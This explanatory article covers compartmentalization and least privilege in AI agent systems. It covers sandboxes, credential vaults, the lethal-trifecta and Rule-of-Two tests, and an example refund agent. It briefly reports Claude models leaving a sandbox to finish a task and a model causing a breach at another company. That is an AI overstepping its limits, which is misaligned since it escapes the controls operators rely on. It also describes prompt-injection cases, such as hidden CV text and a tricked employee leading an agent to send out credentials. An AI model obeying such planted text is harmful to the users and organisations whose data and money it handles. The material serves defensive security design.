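# Compartmentalization in the security design of AI agent systems

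## What compartmentalization is and why agents need it

Compartmentalization means building a computer system so that a break-in or fault in one part stays in that part. The designer divides the system into parts, gives each part only the permissions its work requires, and adds a mechanism that checks every attempt by one part to access another as the system runs. Operating systems, web browsers and mail servers have used the method for decades.

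Engineers are now applying compartmentalization to AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out using a tool, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Agents read mail, edit code, run commands and operate other services, sometimes with nobody watching each step. They can do serious damage if they make a mistake or someone misleads them, and compartmentalization lets the designer limit that damage in advance.

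### Definition and least privilege

Researchers long used the word "compartmentalization" loosely. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") and proposed one model to fit them all. In their model, a subject is a unit of computation, such as a thread of execution. An object is something to which access can be granted or refused, such as a byte of memory or a network socket. Permissions are the actions that subjects may perform on objects, and a protection domain is the largest set of subjects with identical permissions. A compartmentalization of a program is a policy that separates it into two or more protection domains, called compartments, together with the enforcement of that policy at runtime.

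Drawing "mail" and "payments" as two boxes on a diagram does not meet this definition if code in one box can still read the other's memory, and neither does perfectly enforcing a policy that puts everything in one compartment. A boundary is the line between two compartments together with the mechanism that enforces it. The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the boundaries to hold. It usually includes the processor and a reference monitor, which checks each request against the policy, and it may include the operating system's kernel and the compiler.

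Lefeuvre and colleagues covered only divisions inside one program, leaving out containers, virtual machines and the confinement of whole applications, mainly for lack of space. An agent system consists of many programs, often on several machines, so the definition must be extended slightly. The subjects become the model, the program around it, each tool and each process the agent starts. The objects become files, databases, passwords and network destinations. Enforcement changes more, because the containers and virtual machines that the review left out enforce much of the separation in an agent system.

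The usual basis for deciding what the policy should allow is the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user has only the privileges the job requires. Compartmentalization applies this principle to the parts of a system as well as to the whole. The parts still have to communicate, so each boundary has an interface through which requests pass. If the more privileged side carries out requests without checking them properly, an attacker on the less privileged side can use the other side's authority. Security engineers call a program that can be misused in this way a confused deputy.

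### A worked case: OpenSSH

Many administrators use OpenSSH to log in to remote computers. Its server has to accept data from strangers before authenticating them, and it also needs the machine's highest privileges, for instance to open a terminal for the person logging in. In the older design, one process did both jobs, so a single programming error in the code that handled network data could give a stranger control of the machine. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split the work between two processes, as they described in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003).

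A small privileged process, the monitor, starts a child process that gives up its privileges and handles the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused user identity, and the only part of the file system it can access is an empty directory in which it cannot create files. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks the request, performs the operation and returns the result. The list of permitted requests is short and changes as the login proceeds. At first the child may request only a set of parameters for the key exchange and a signature, each once. After the key exchange it may only have the monitor check whether a user name is valid, and after that it may submit passwords or other proofs of identity. If the child sends a request that is not currently permitted, the monitor shuts down.

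The server must prove its identity with a private key. In a signature request, the child submits a hash and receives a signature without ever holding the key. Giving the child the key would have been simpler, but this design prevents an attacker who has taken over the child from stealing it, though the attacker can still obtain a signature. Designers of agent systems now treat passwords and access tokens in much the same way.

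The split required relatively little code and barely slowed logins. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines, added roughly three thousand, and measured an uncompressed login at 0.774 seconds, compared with 0.767 before. About two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, now ran without privilege. They inferred that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privilege, a rough estimate that assumes bugs are spread evenly across the code. The record of actual flaws is better evidence. The split would have limited the damage from several known holes, including one in a compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found, and it did limit the damage from holes discovered later.

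A captured child process could still open local network connections or try to exhaust the machine's resources, and the scheme relied on a sound operating system. But OpenSSH's developers have kept extending the separation. They removed support for turning it off, according to their notes to *Release 9.8*, and they wrote in *Splitting sshd* that they eventually wanted to keep all privileged code in a separate program file from the unprivileged code.

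### The parts of an agent system and one turn of the loop

An agent system has more parts than a login server, and they are more varied. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs the loop, passes on the model's tool calls and returns the results. Tools are the operations the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a command line. Commands and generated code run in an execution environment, which may be the user's laptop or a temporary container on a server. Memory is whatever persists between steps or sessions, such as logs, notes and saved preferences. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give the system access to other services.

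Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described one turn of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions, a description of the local environment and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, in this case a command to print the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user, which ends the turn. The user's next message starts a new turn, with the earlier conversation included in the prompt.

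A model can affect the outside world only when the harness turns its text into an action, which leaves room for a check that does not depend on the model's judgement. The Codex prompt lists the folders the agent may write to, but the sandbox around the command line enforces those limits. That sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool. Tools that the user adds through outside servers must supply their own protection, so two tools in the same list may have very different restrictions.

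The security of an agent system depends on where its parts are placed as much as on what they are. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a hosted service that at first kept the session log, the harness and the execution environment in one container. Code written by the model ran next to the credentials, so an attacker who could influence the model only had to get it to read its own environment to steal the tokens. The attacker could then have used them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have helped, but Anthropic's engineers did not want to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them. They moved the credentials out of reach of the environment where the code runs.

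### Who needs protection from whom

Lefeuvre and colleagues distinguish three trust models, which designers can combine.

- In a sandbox, the designer distrusts one part and cuts its privileges to protect the rest. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs model-written code in a temporary container whose files last for one session.
- A safebox is the reverse: the designer trusts one part and cuts everyone else's access to it. The redesigned hosted service keeps certain tokens in a vault. A proxy outside the execution environment fetches a token and makes the call, and not even the harness handles it.
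- Under mutual distrust, each side loses its privileges over the other. The sessions of two customers on the same agent service stand in this relation, since either might be hostile or compromised.

A boundary can protect three properties: integrity, confidentiality and availability. Integrity means that a subject cannot write outside its compartment, confidentiality means that it cannot read outside it, and availability means that it cannot keep other compartments from running normally. A boundary can protect one of these without protecting the others. An agent with a read-only connection to a customer database cannot corrupt the records, but it can copy them all, and it can send enough queries to make the database very slow. Lefeuvre and colleagues treat integrity as the precondition for the other two. For example, a process that can overwrite the rules for network access can give itself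 permission to send data out.

### Why any text may steer an agent

Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. A database can fix the structure of a query before processing what a user typed into a form, so the typed text cannot become a command. Language models have no equivalent. They receive system instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers mark some passages as more authoritative than others and train models to prioritize them, but no mechanism guarantees that a model will.

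Prompt injection exploits this with text that reaches a model as data or as a request and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The Record gave the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by adding the missing check, but the agency thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. SecurityBrief UK reported that the agency advised limiting the impact of a successful attack by controlling which systems the model can reach and which actions it can trigger.

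Developers also cannot forbid agents to follow instructions found in data, because an agent does this whenever it reads a tool's manual in order to use the tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a web page that loads scripts from elsewhere. Browsers know where a script came from and run it under restrictions, whereas an agent often has no reliable record of where an instruction originated. Some designs hand untrusted text to a second model that has no tools, but most agents use the same model to read and to act. A cautious designer therefore assumes that anyone who wrote part of the prompt may gain control of everything the model is authorized to do. If an agent reads web pages and can send mail from a company account, anyone who wrote a page it visits might be able to send mail from that account.

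Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that a model can enforce the boundary itself. A model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, and attackers can search for inputs that get through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the same case and proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The model can request any action, but a separate component decides whether to allow it. Better-behaved models still help, but the system's security does not depend on their behaviour alone.

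Agents also make least privilege harder to apply. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task isn't known until a user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to leave a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes, and the agent has already read text that strangers may have written. Reliably deriving such policies from an English request is still an open research problem, and existing systems mostly grant broader permissions than any single task needs.

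### Three sources of harm and the blast radius

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) sorts the risks into three groups, of which external attackers are only one. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do harm, either out of malice or through carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. In model misbehaviour, the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. External attackers work through tools, files or the network, using prompt injection or conventional hacking. Model misbehaviour has already occurred. Anthropic has seen its Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and in July 2026 OpenAI traced a breach at another AI company to one of its own models, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

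Real cases do not always fit one group. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving an agent a harmless-looking prompt that also asked it to send out credentials, and the agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was an outsider to the agent, but the instruction came from its legitimate user, so a filter that checks web pages and files for suspicious text would have missed it. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's environment would have prevented the theft without anyone having to identify the attacker or the motive. One boundary can therefore limit all three sources of harm, because it restricts the action regardless of the cause.

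A weakness of compartmentalization is that its boundaries don't distinguish proper from improper uses of a permission. An agent allowed to delete files in a folder can delete the wrong ones. Compartmentalization limits harm to what the policy allows, so an agent can still do a lot of harm under a broad policy.

Anthropic's engineers divide the risk of a deployment into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They call the potential damage the blast radius, which covers everything that can be read, changed or stopped once a given component is compromised or fails. In the simplest case, expected harm is *p* × *d*, where *p* is the chance of a failure and *d* is the damage it causes. For example, if an attacker fools a hypothetical agent in one task out of a thousand, and the agent's credential gives access to the records of 500 customers, the expected loss is half a customer's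 records per task. If each task instead gets a credential for only one customer, the agent is just as easy to fool, but the expected loss falls to a thousandth of a customer's records per task.

Training and filtering mainly reduce *p*. Compartmentalization mainly reduces *d*, though OpenSSH's split also lowered *p* by reducing the amount of code in which a bug could yield special privileges. In Anthropic's experience, safeguards have steadily lowered *p*, while *d* has grown because people give more capable agents more access. The company held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too large.

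Other protections also rely on compartmentalization. A vault is useless if the code it should be protected from can read its memory. Investigators cannot trust a log that the agent could have rewritten, and a monitoring program that the agent can switch off will not stop it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning often share one structural cause, a loss of isolation at one of five boundaries around the agent. Their survey sorts papers by where isolation first fails, so the pattern partly reflects how they sorted them. It still gives designers something practical to look for, because a single missing boundary can expose a system to several attacks that go by different names.

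## Deciding what to separate

Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to read customer support mail, look up customer records, issue refunds and write replies. In the simplest design, one agent does all of this with one set of permissions. To limit the damage a compromised agent can do, the designer has to divide the work by component or by session.

### Separating by component or by session

Designers can separate an agent system by component, so that one compartment reads mail and another makes payments, or by session, so that every compartment does the same job but handles a different customer or task.

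Lefeuvre and colleagues describe the same choice in conventional software. Code-centric separation treats regions of code as the subjects. For example, a program can confine its image-decoding library so that a flaw there does not expose everything else. Data-centric separation treats running processes or threads as the subjects. It can separate a web server's worker processes, which run the same code but serve different visitors. Code-centric separation suits a program whose designer distrusts a particular piece of code, or one that keeps a secret, such as a cryptographic key, in a particular place. Data-centric separation suits a program whose users distrust one another, especially if each has secrets. A hybrid also limits each process or thread to certain code.

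Agents fit this scheme only loosely, because a mail-reading agent and a refund agent may run the same model with the same code. They differ in the text they read, the tools the harness gives them and the credentials those tools use. The reasoning still applies. Component separation makes sense when some inputs are much less trustworthy than others, or some tools are much more dangerous. Session separation makes sense when all users need the same tools but must not see one another's data.

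The support assistant needs separation both by component and by customer. If the shop separates only by component, a single mail-reading agent may work through the whole day's queue, and a malicious message stays in its context while it reads the next customers' mail. Separating only by customer limits a malicious message to exposing one customer's record, but the session that reads the message can still issue refunds.

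Finer divisions come closer to least privilege, but Lefeuvre and colleagues point out that interfaces deep inside a program are harder to protect against confused deputies, and that the policy becomes harder to write and reason about. A separate compartment for every database query would leave the shop with dozens of interfaces to check.

### The support assistant as one agent and as three compartments

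Suppose the shop chooses three compartments and starts each one fresh for every case. The mail compartment reads one message and fills in a form with an order number and a request type chosen from a short list. The records compartment reads the record of the customer who placed that order and recommends a refund or a refusal. The refund compartment can refund up to the price of the order, and only to the card used to pay for it. An ordinary program passes the forms along and sends one of several standard replies to the customer's address on file.

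| Resource | One agent | Mail compartment | Records compartment | Refund compartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail | Reads all | Reads one message | None | None |
| Customer records | Reads all | None | Reads one customer's | Reads the price of one order |
| Refunds | Any amount, to any account | None | None | Up to the order's price, to the original card |
| Outgoing mail | Any text, to anyone | None | None | None |

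An attacker can start from any text that one of the models reads. In the single-agent design, it doesn't matter which text the attacker uses, because one agent reads all of it in the same context and holds all the permissions.

| Where the attack starts | What the attacker reaches with one agent | What the attacker reaches with three compartments |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's message | All mail, all records, any refund, mail to anyone | That message, and a false refund request |
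| Text in a customer's record, such as a delivery note | The same | That customer's record, and a false recommendation |
| Text in a response from the payment tool | The same | One refund, up to the price of one order |

With three compartments, the worst outcome of a single case is an undeserved refund to the card used to buy the goods. This is ordinary refund fraud, which shops faced before they had agents. But an attacker who sends a thousand messages can try it on a thousand orders, so the shop also needs a daily limit on the total refunded.

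The second table is accurate only if the refund compartment looks up the price itself and the forms contain no free text. If the refund compartment accepted a price from the records compartment, an attacker who controlled the records compartment could choose the refund amount, and the refund compartment would be a confused deputy. If the forms allowed free text, the attacker could send instructions along with the order number.

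OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a useful measure for comparing such designs, the "maximum completed effect." This is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. For the single agent, that could be emptying the refund account. The guide also considers an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Even if this agent needs approval before sending anything, it will already have read the records and may be able to disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent reads and what it can send.

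### The five boundaries around an agent

An access table lists permissions but does not show the connection where an attack could begin. Jing and colleagues divide the connections around an agent into five boundaries. The right-hand column applies these boundaries to the support assistant.

| Boundary | Where the failure begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | Content from a user starts to set the agent's rules | An employee pastes in text that overrides the refund limit |
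| Agent–tool | The agent treats a tool's description or output as an instruction | A payment tool's response tells the agent to refund more orders |
| Agent–execution | The system carries out the model's output without an adequate check | The harness pays whatever amount the model writes |
| Agent–agent | One agent trusts another's message by default | The refund agent pays because the mail agent reports a manager's approval |
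| System–environment | Outside content gains authority once the agent has read it | A customer's mail tells the agent to export all records |

Data has to cross these boundaries all the time. Jing and colleagues give each interface *i* a contract Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ), which sets the trust, authority, capability and state that may pass through it. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds the contract. In a chain of transfers, the earliest violated interface is the primary boundary, and any later violations count as propagation. Suppose a customer's message persuades the assistant to request a large refund and the harness pays it. The primary boundary is system–environment, and the failure then spreads to agent–execution.

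The primary boundary is where the failure began, which may not be the best place to stop it. In this example, the failure began when the model mistook data for an instruction. Nobody can yet reliably prevent that, but the harness can reliably refuse a payment above the limit. A designer should trace the failure's whole path and put the firmest check where ordinary code can decide whether to allow the action. Jing and colleagues found that researchers have relatively mature tests for attacks through users and outside content, but have studied checks on execution and isolation between agents less systematically.

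### Two rules for finding dangerous combinations

Some permissions are harmless separately but dangerous together. Simon Willison (2025) gave developers a simple test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it has all three of these properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. The single-agent support assistant has all three properties, while each of the three compartments lacks at least one.

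Removing any one property breaks the attack chain. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, considers outside communication the easiest to remove, since the agent stays mostly useful without it. OpenAI did roughly this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outbound network requests. An injected instruction can still distort the answer, but it has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Designers can easily overlook some of these ways, because loading an image or offering the user a link can also carry data out.

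The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads customers' mail and issues refunds but cannot access private records lacks one of the trifecta's three elements, yet an attacker could still trick it into issuing fraudulent refunds. Willison acknowledged this gap in his series *Prompt injection* (2025) and welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent no more than two of three properties within a session:

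- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that could forward a user's private mail to an attacker. Letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders removes [A]. Running it in a test environment without sensitive data removes [B]. Letting it write only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, restricts [C]. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

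Adding "change state" to the third property extends it to refunds, deletions and other harmful actions. Meta's diagram still labelled the combination of [A] and [C] "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads hostile text and can change state may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can only change things that do not matter. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

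On Ayzenberg's reading, the refund system counts as sensitive, so the rule correctly flags an agent that reads customers' mail and pays refunds. But the designer now has to recognize every sensitive system, and a notes file that another agent will read tomorrow is easier to miss than the refund system.

The rule also treats access to one customer's record the same as access to all of them, so it gives the shop no reason to prefer the narrower permission. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

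A more serious gap appears when several agents work together. The mail compartment has only [A], and the refund compartment has only [B] and [C], so each passes the check. But if the mail compartment can put free text in its form, the refund compartment also processes untrustworthy input, which is [A], and so has all three properties. The designer therefore has to follow text across every hand-off before counting properties. OpenAI similarly recommends reviewing capabilities both individually and in combination.

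Human supervision, the rule's fallback, is less reliable than it sounds. Willison reports an August 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission at various steps. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automated alternative, auto mode, would have blocked 89% of these commands. A person who approves one large refund a day may do better than someone who clicks through hundreds of routine requests, but a designer should not assume that an approval button removes [C].

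Anthropic also published evidence that newer models resist the attacks these rules address. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts across 72 scenarios against systems that included recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded against those models. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Even if all the attempts had been independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes in 720 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, or four per thousand malicious messages. The evidence is weaker than that because the attempts reused the same 72 scenarios. The result suggests that successful injections are much rarer with newer models, but it does not justify letting a support agent issue unlimited refunds.

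### Too much privilege and too little

A policy that grants too much privilege lets an attacker or a mistaken agent do more damage, and one that grants too little blocks legitimate work.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent with too much access. An organization lets the agent install software patches and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

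People usually notice too little privilege sooner than too much, because something stops working. Lefeuvre and colleagues cite a case in which an overly strict list of permitted system calls broke OpenSSH. In the support assistant, the refund compartment can pay only the original card, so it fails when a customer has closed that account. The standard replies also can't answer unusual questions. Staff can handle such cases by hand, but if there are many, somebody will be tempted to give the agent broader access. OpenAI warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed alternatives, so an overly tight policy may make the system less secure.

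Automated methods for deriving a policy tend to grant either too much or too little. Static analysis examines a program without running it and grants everything the program might need, which often gives compartments excess privileges. Dynamic analysis watches the program run and grants only what it used, so the program may fail on a case that never came up. According to Lefeuvre and colleagues, nobody had measured how much the excess privileges from static analysis weaken security. The shop would face the same choice between permitting every tool the assistant might conceivably need and permitting only the actions recorded in a month of cases. The second policy might fail on a closed account if none came up that month.

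Some distinctions are hard to express as permissions. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorized it to enter into a new contract. OpenAI proposes tying permission to the task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

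### Why designers still draw the boundaries by hand

These difficulties predate agents and help explain why compartmentalization remains uncommon. Lefeuvre and colleagues searched the source code of 1,520 widely installed applications in the Debian Linux archive for keywords associated with privilege separation. They found at most 56 with a compartmentalized design, under 4%, though the search may have missed programs that describe it differently. They added five other programs to reach their 61 mainstream systems, which they sorted into 13 classes. Academics or security professionals had written the programs in eight of the classes, and more than 40 of the 61 programs came from one project, the security-focused operating system OpenBSD.

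Developers chose the boundaries by hand in every case except Firefox's confinement of individual libraries, where they used tools that grew out of a research project. Nearly all the programs had only two or three compartments, partly because dividing a program more finely by hand takes a lot of work.

Most of the 211 research efforts addressed only part of the problem, such as choosing a policy or enforcing it, and the parts often did not fit together. Automated tools also have little information about what a program's data means, so they are worse than a knowledgeable developer at preventing confused deputies and leaks. All the automated methods that Lefeuvre and colleagues classified were code-centric, although practitioners often use data-centric separation.

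Speed was another obstacle. Microsoft separated the graphics system from the rest of the Windows NT kernel in the early 1990s, then reversed this in version 4.0 because the separation slowed performance. Hardware has improved since, but overhead still influences what developers ship.

Lefeuvre and colleagues also found that more of the programs had gained their boundaries after the original design than had started with them. Developers with enough skill and time can therefore divide an established system. The designer of an agent system has a further advantage, because the harness already contains an explicit list of tools, which are natural places to separate components. A support service needs separation by customer or session just as much, but existing tools offer less help with it.

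### What official and industry guidance asks for

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends both kinds of separation. AWS's *Design principles* advise developers to partition memory, tools and communication channels along trust boundaries, with separate namespaces for sessions, users, customer organizations and agents. They also state that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary." AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarizes its response to a January 2026 US government inquiry, calls for fixed controls outside the model to determine which tools, operations and data the model can use. The reason it gives is much the same as that of Christodorescu and colleagues. AWS sells a product that implements this advice, but the argument does not depend on it.

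The Australian agency wrote its guidance with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May. The agencies ask developers to separate agents by function and to apply strict controls where one agent hands work to another. They ask operators to put high-risk agents in separate domains and to deny agents write access to logs.

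One of its scenarios closely resembles the shop's problem. An organization gives a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without properly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on old authorization decisions instead of checking each request. The agents are poorly separated, so the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, and the guidance includes no measurements of how much each recommendation would help.

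The agencies also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading of this advice would rule out a support assistant with access to customer records, even if the shop divided the assistant carefully.

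## Confining where an agent's code runs

A coding agent may install a package from the internet, run a test suite and execute a script the model has just written, and any of these could do damage. Designers therefore enforce the compartments they have chosen by running such code in a confined environment. The underlying computer is called the host, and if the environment has its own operating system, that system is called the guest.

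### Four kinds of confinement

Methods of confining an agent's code differ mainly in how directly the code can use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls memory, files and devices, and programs use its services through system calls. A bug in the kernel can give a program control of the whole computer.

An operating-system sandbox runs the code as an ordinary process, but the host's kernel blocks some of its requests. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap and Landlock do it on Linux. The policy might let a process write only to one project folder and block network access. Because the code still makes requests to the kernel that confines it, a kernel bug can defeat the sandbox. The documentation for gVisor, an alternative from Google, describes code confined this way as "only one system call away from host compromise".

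A container packages a program with its libraries and gives it a separate view of files, processes and the network. It still uses the host's kernel, so it is not necessarily stronger than a well-configured sandbox, though it usually hides more of the host by default.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, written from scratch as an ordinary program, handles every system call from the confined code. If the code asks for its process number, for example, gVisor answers from its own table without consulting the host. When gVisor does need the host, it can use only a short list of calls. An attacker would have to defeat both kernels, which share no code. The drawback is that programs can't use any kernel feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt, and gVisor can be slow for work that makes many system calls. *Caging the Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents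 in healthcare, put the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. The model itself took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls its access to the hardware. The designer must trust the hypervisor and the software that imitates disks and network cards. Ordinary virtual machines reserve memory and take time to boot. MicroVMs such as Firecracker omit most of the imitated devices and start quickly enough that *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system for running agents, gives every job its own machine.

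The start-up times below come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which introduces a fast Linux sandbox of the same name. Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker, a widely used container system, so the figures for other systems are rough.

| Method | Shared with the host | What must work correctly | Start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel and permitted files | Host kernel | 6 to 30 ms | Tools need access to their temporary folders |
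| Container | Kernel | Host kernel and container software | About 300 ms | Needs an image with the right packages |
| gVisor | A short list of kernel calls | gVisor, with the host kernel as a second barrier | About 200 ms | Lacks some kernel features |
| MicroVM | Hardware | Hypervisor and imitated devices | About 100 ms | Needs hardware support for virtualization |

Start-up time affects how finely a designer can divide the work. If an agent runs thirty commands a minute, starting a new container for each adds nine seconds of waiting, while using Sandlock adds about a fifth of a second. But installing software can take much longer than starting the environment. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three large Python packages and had nothing stored locally. It was ready after 17.4 seconds, of which downloading and unpacking the packages took 15.0.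 A service can avoid most of this delay by preparing environments in advance.

Confinement also interferes with ordinary work. *SideKernel* (2026) put five microVM products for coding agents on macOS through 23 tests of things a developer might want to do. Two products passed 19 tests and the other three passed 12. One of the top two was SideKernel itself, so the ranking deserves some caution.

### Why a product can be weaker than its method

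A product's settings and updates can matter as much as its method of confinement. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products with their default settings, checking which of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks the confined code could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor and 11 in an ordinary container product. The three microVM products varied widely, with 7 reachable in one built on Firecracker and 11 and 12 in the other two. These counts do not measure how easy an attack would be, because code in a microVM normally calls the guest's own kernel.

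The container product received security fixes promptly, but it ran its containers in a privileged mode that ruled out several standard protections. One microVM product had sound protections but had used the same hypervisor version for at least 471 days, missing important fixes.

Some coding agents leave confinement to other software. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. Codex and Gemini CLI had their own sandboxes, each requiring thousands of lines of code, and Claude Code offered one as an option. Hermes relied on external environments for confinement. Pi's developers chose not to build a partial sandbox because users might mistake it for a security boundary.

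### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses three of these methods in three products. It chose them based partly on what the agent needs to access and partly on whether the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

Claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, never on the user's computer, so the main risks are to Anthropic's own systems and to other customers. Before launch, the engineers spent most of their security effort on the network configuration and internal logins around the container. The design limits damage well, but the agent cannot work directly on a user's files.

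Claude Code runs on a developer's machine because it needs the developer's files and tools. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing one, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable because most users were developers who could recognize a dangerous shell command. But users soon paid less attention to the permission prompts, so Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, which reduced the prompts by 84%. The sandbox lets the agent write to the project folder without asking and blocks network access by default.

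That figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. The sandbox lets Anthropic save the user's attention for actions that cross the boundary. Code in the sandbox can still read broadly, so keeping data private depends heavily on the network block.

Claude Cowork does general office work, and many of its users can't tell whether a shell command is safe. Asking them to approve one would make them responsible for a decision they don't know how to make. Anthropic concluded that these users need a boundary that is always on, so it put the agent in a full virtual machine. On the host, the virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Passwords stay in the host's keychain. The product can mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. A compromised agent could still damage files in a writable folder, and it could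 also reach any outside services the user connects.

Matching the boundary to the user makes sense, but even expert users may not pay close attention. Anthropic expects that as models write more ambitious commands, developers will find it harder to notice when an agent goes off course.

### Where the harness runs

The harness can run outside the confined environment or inside it with the agent's code. Where it runs determines who can make exceptions to the confinement and what stays secure after a break-in.

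In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can therefore lead it to run a command outside the sandbox. In the first version of Cowork, the whole harness ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside the machine could grant an exception.

Anthropic later moved Cowork's harness to the host for reliability and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It judged the security impact minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network the code can access. But the harness is now part of the trusted computing base. It reads text that an attacker may have influenced, and a flaw in it could expose the host directly. Anthropic also moved locally installed tool servers to the host, where the virtual machine no longer confines them. It treats them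 like any other software a user installs, and company administrators decide which to allow.

| | Harness inside the guest | Harness outside the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions to confinement | No outside harness can grant them | The harness can grant them if its design allows |
| An attacker controls the guest | The attacker also controls the harness and its checks | The harness and its checks can survive |
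| The harness has a flaw | The guest still contains the damage | The flaw may expose the host |

An attacker who gains full administrator control of the guest can switch off any protection that the guest's kernel enforces. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's virtual machine, two operate outside that kernel and would keep working. The attacker still could not open a folder that the host had never shared or take a password from the host's keychain.

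A designer can also split the harness, keeping the agent's loop inside the sandbox and moving authority over its actions outside. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its tools in one virtual machine and a supervisor in another. The agent's machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own. It sends each request to the supervisor, which checks it against the policy, supplies any credentials and records the operation in a log. Special hardware protects the two machines from each other and from the host's operating system. An attacker who controlled the agent's entire machine would still be bound by the policy and could not alter the log.

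This protection depends on the supervisor, the hardware and its firmware being sound. It also reduced network bandwidth by at least half on a development board, and file performance by less than 15%. Most agent tasks spend far more time waiting for the model than moving data, so the slower network may matter little.

### IsolateGPT and separation inside the agent

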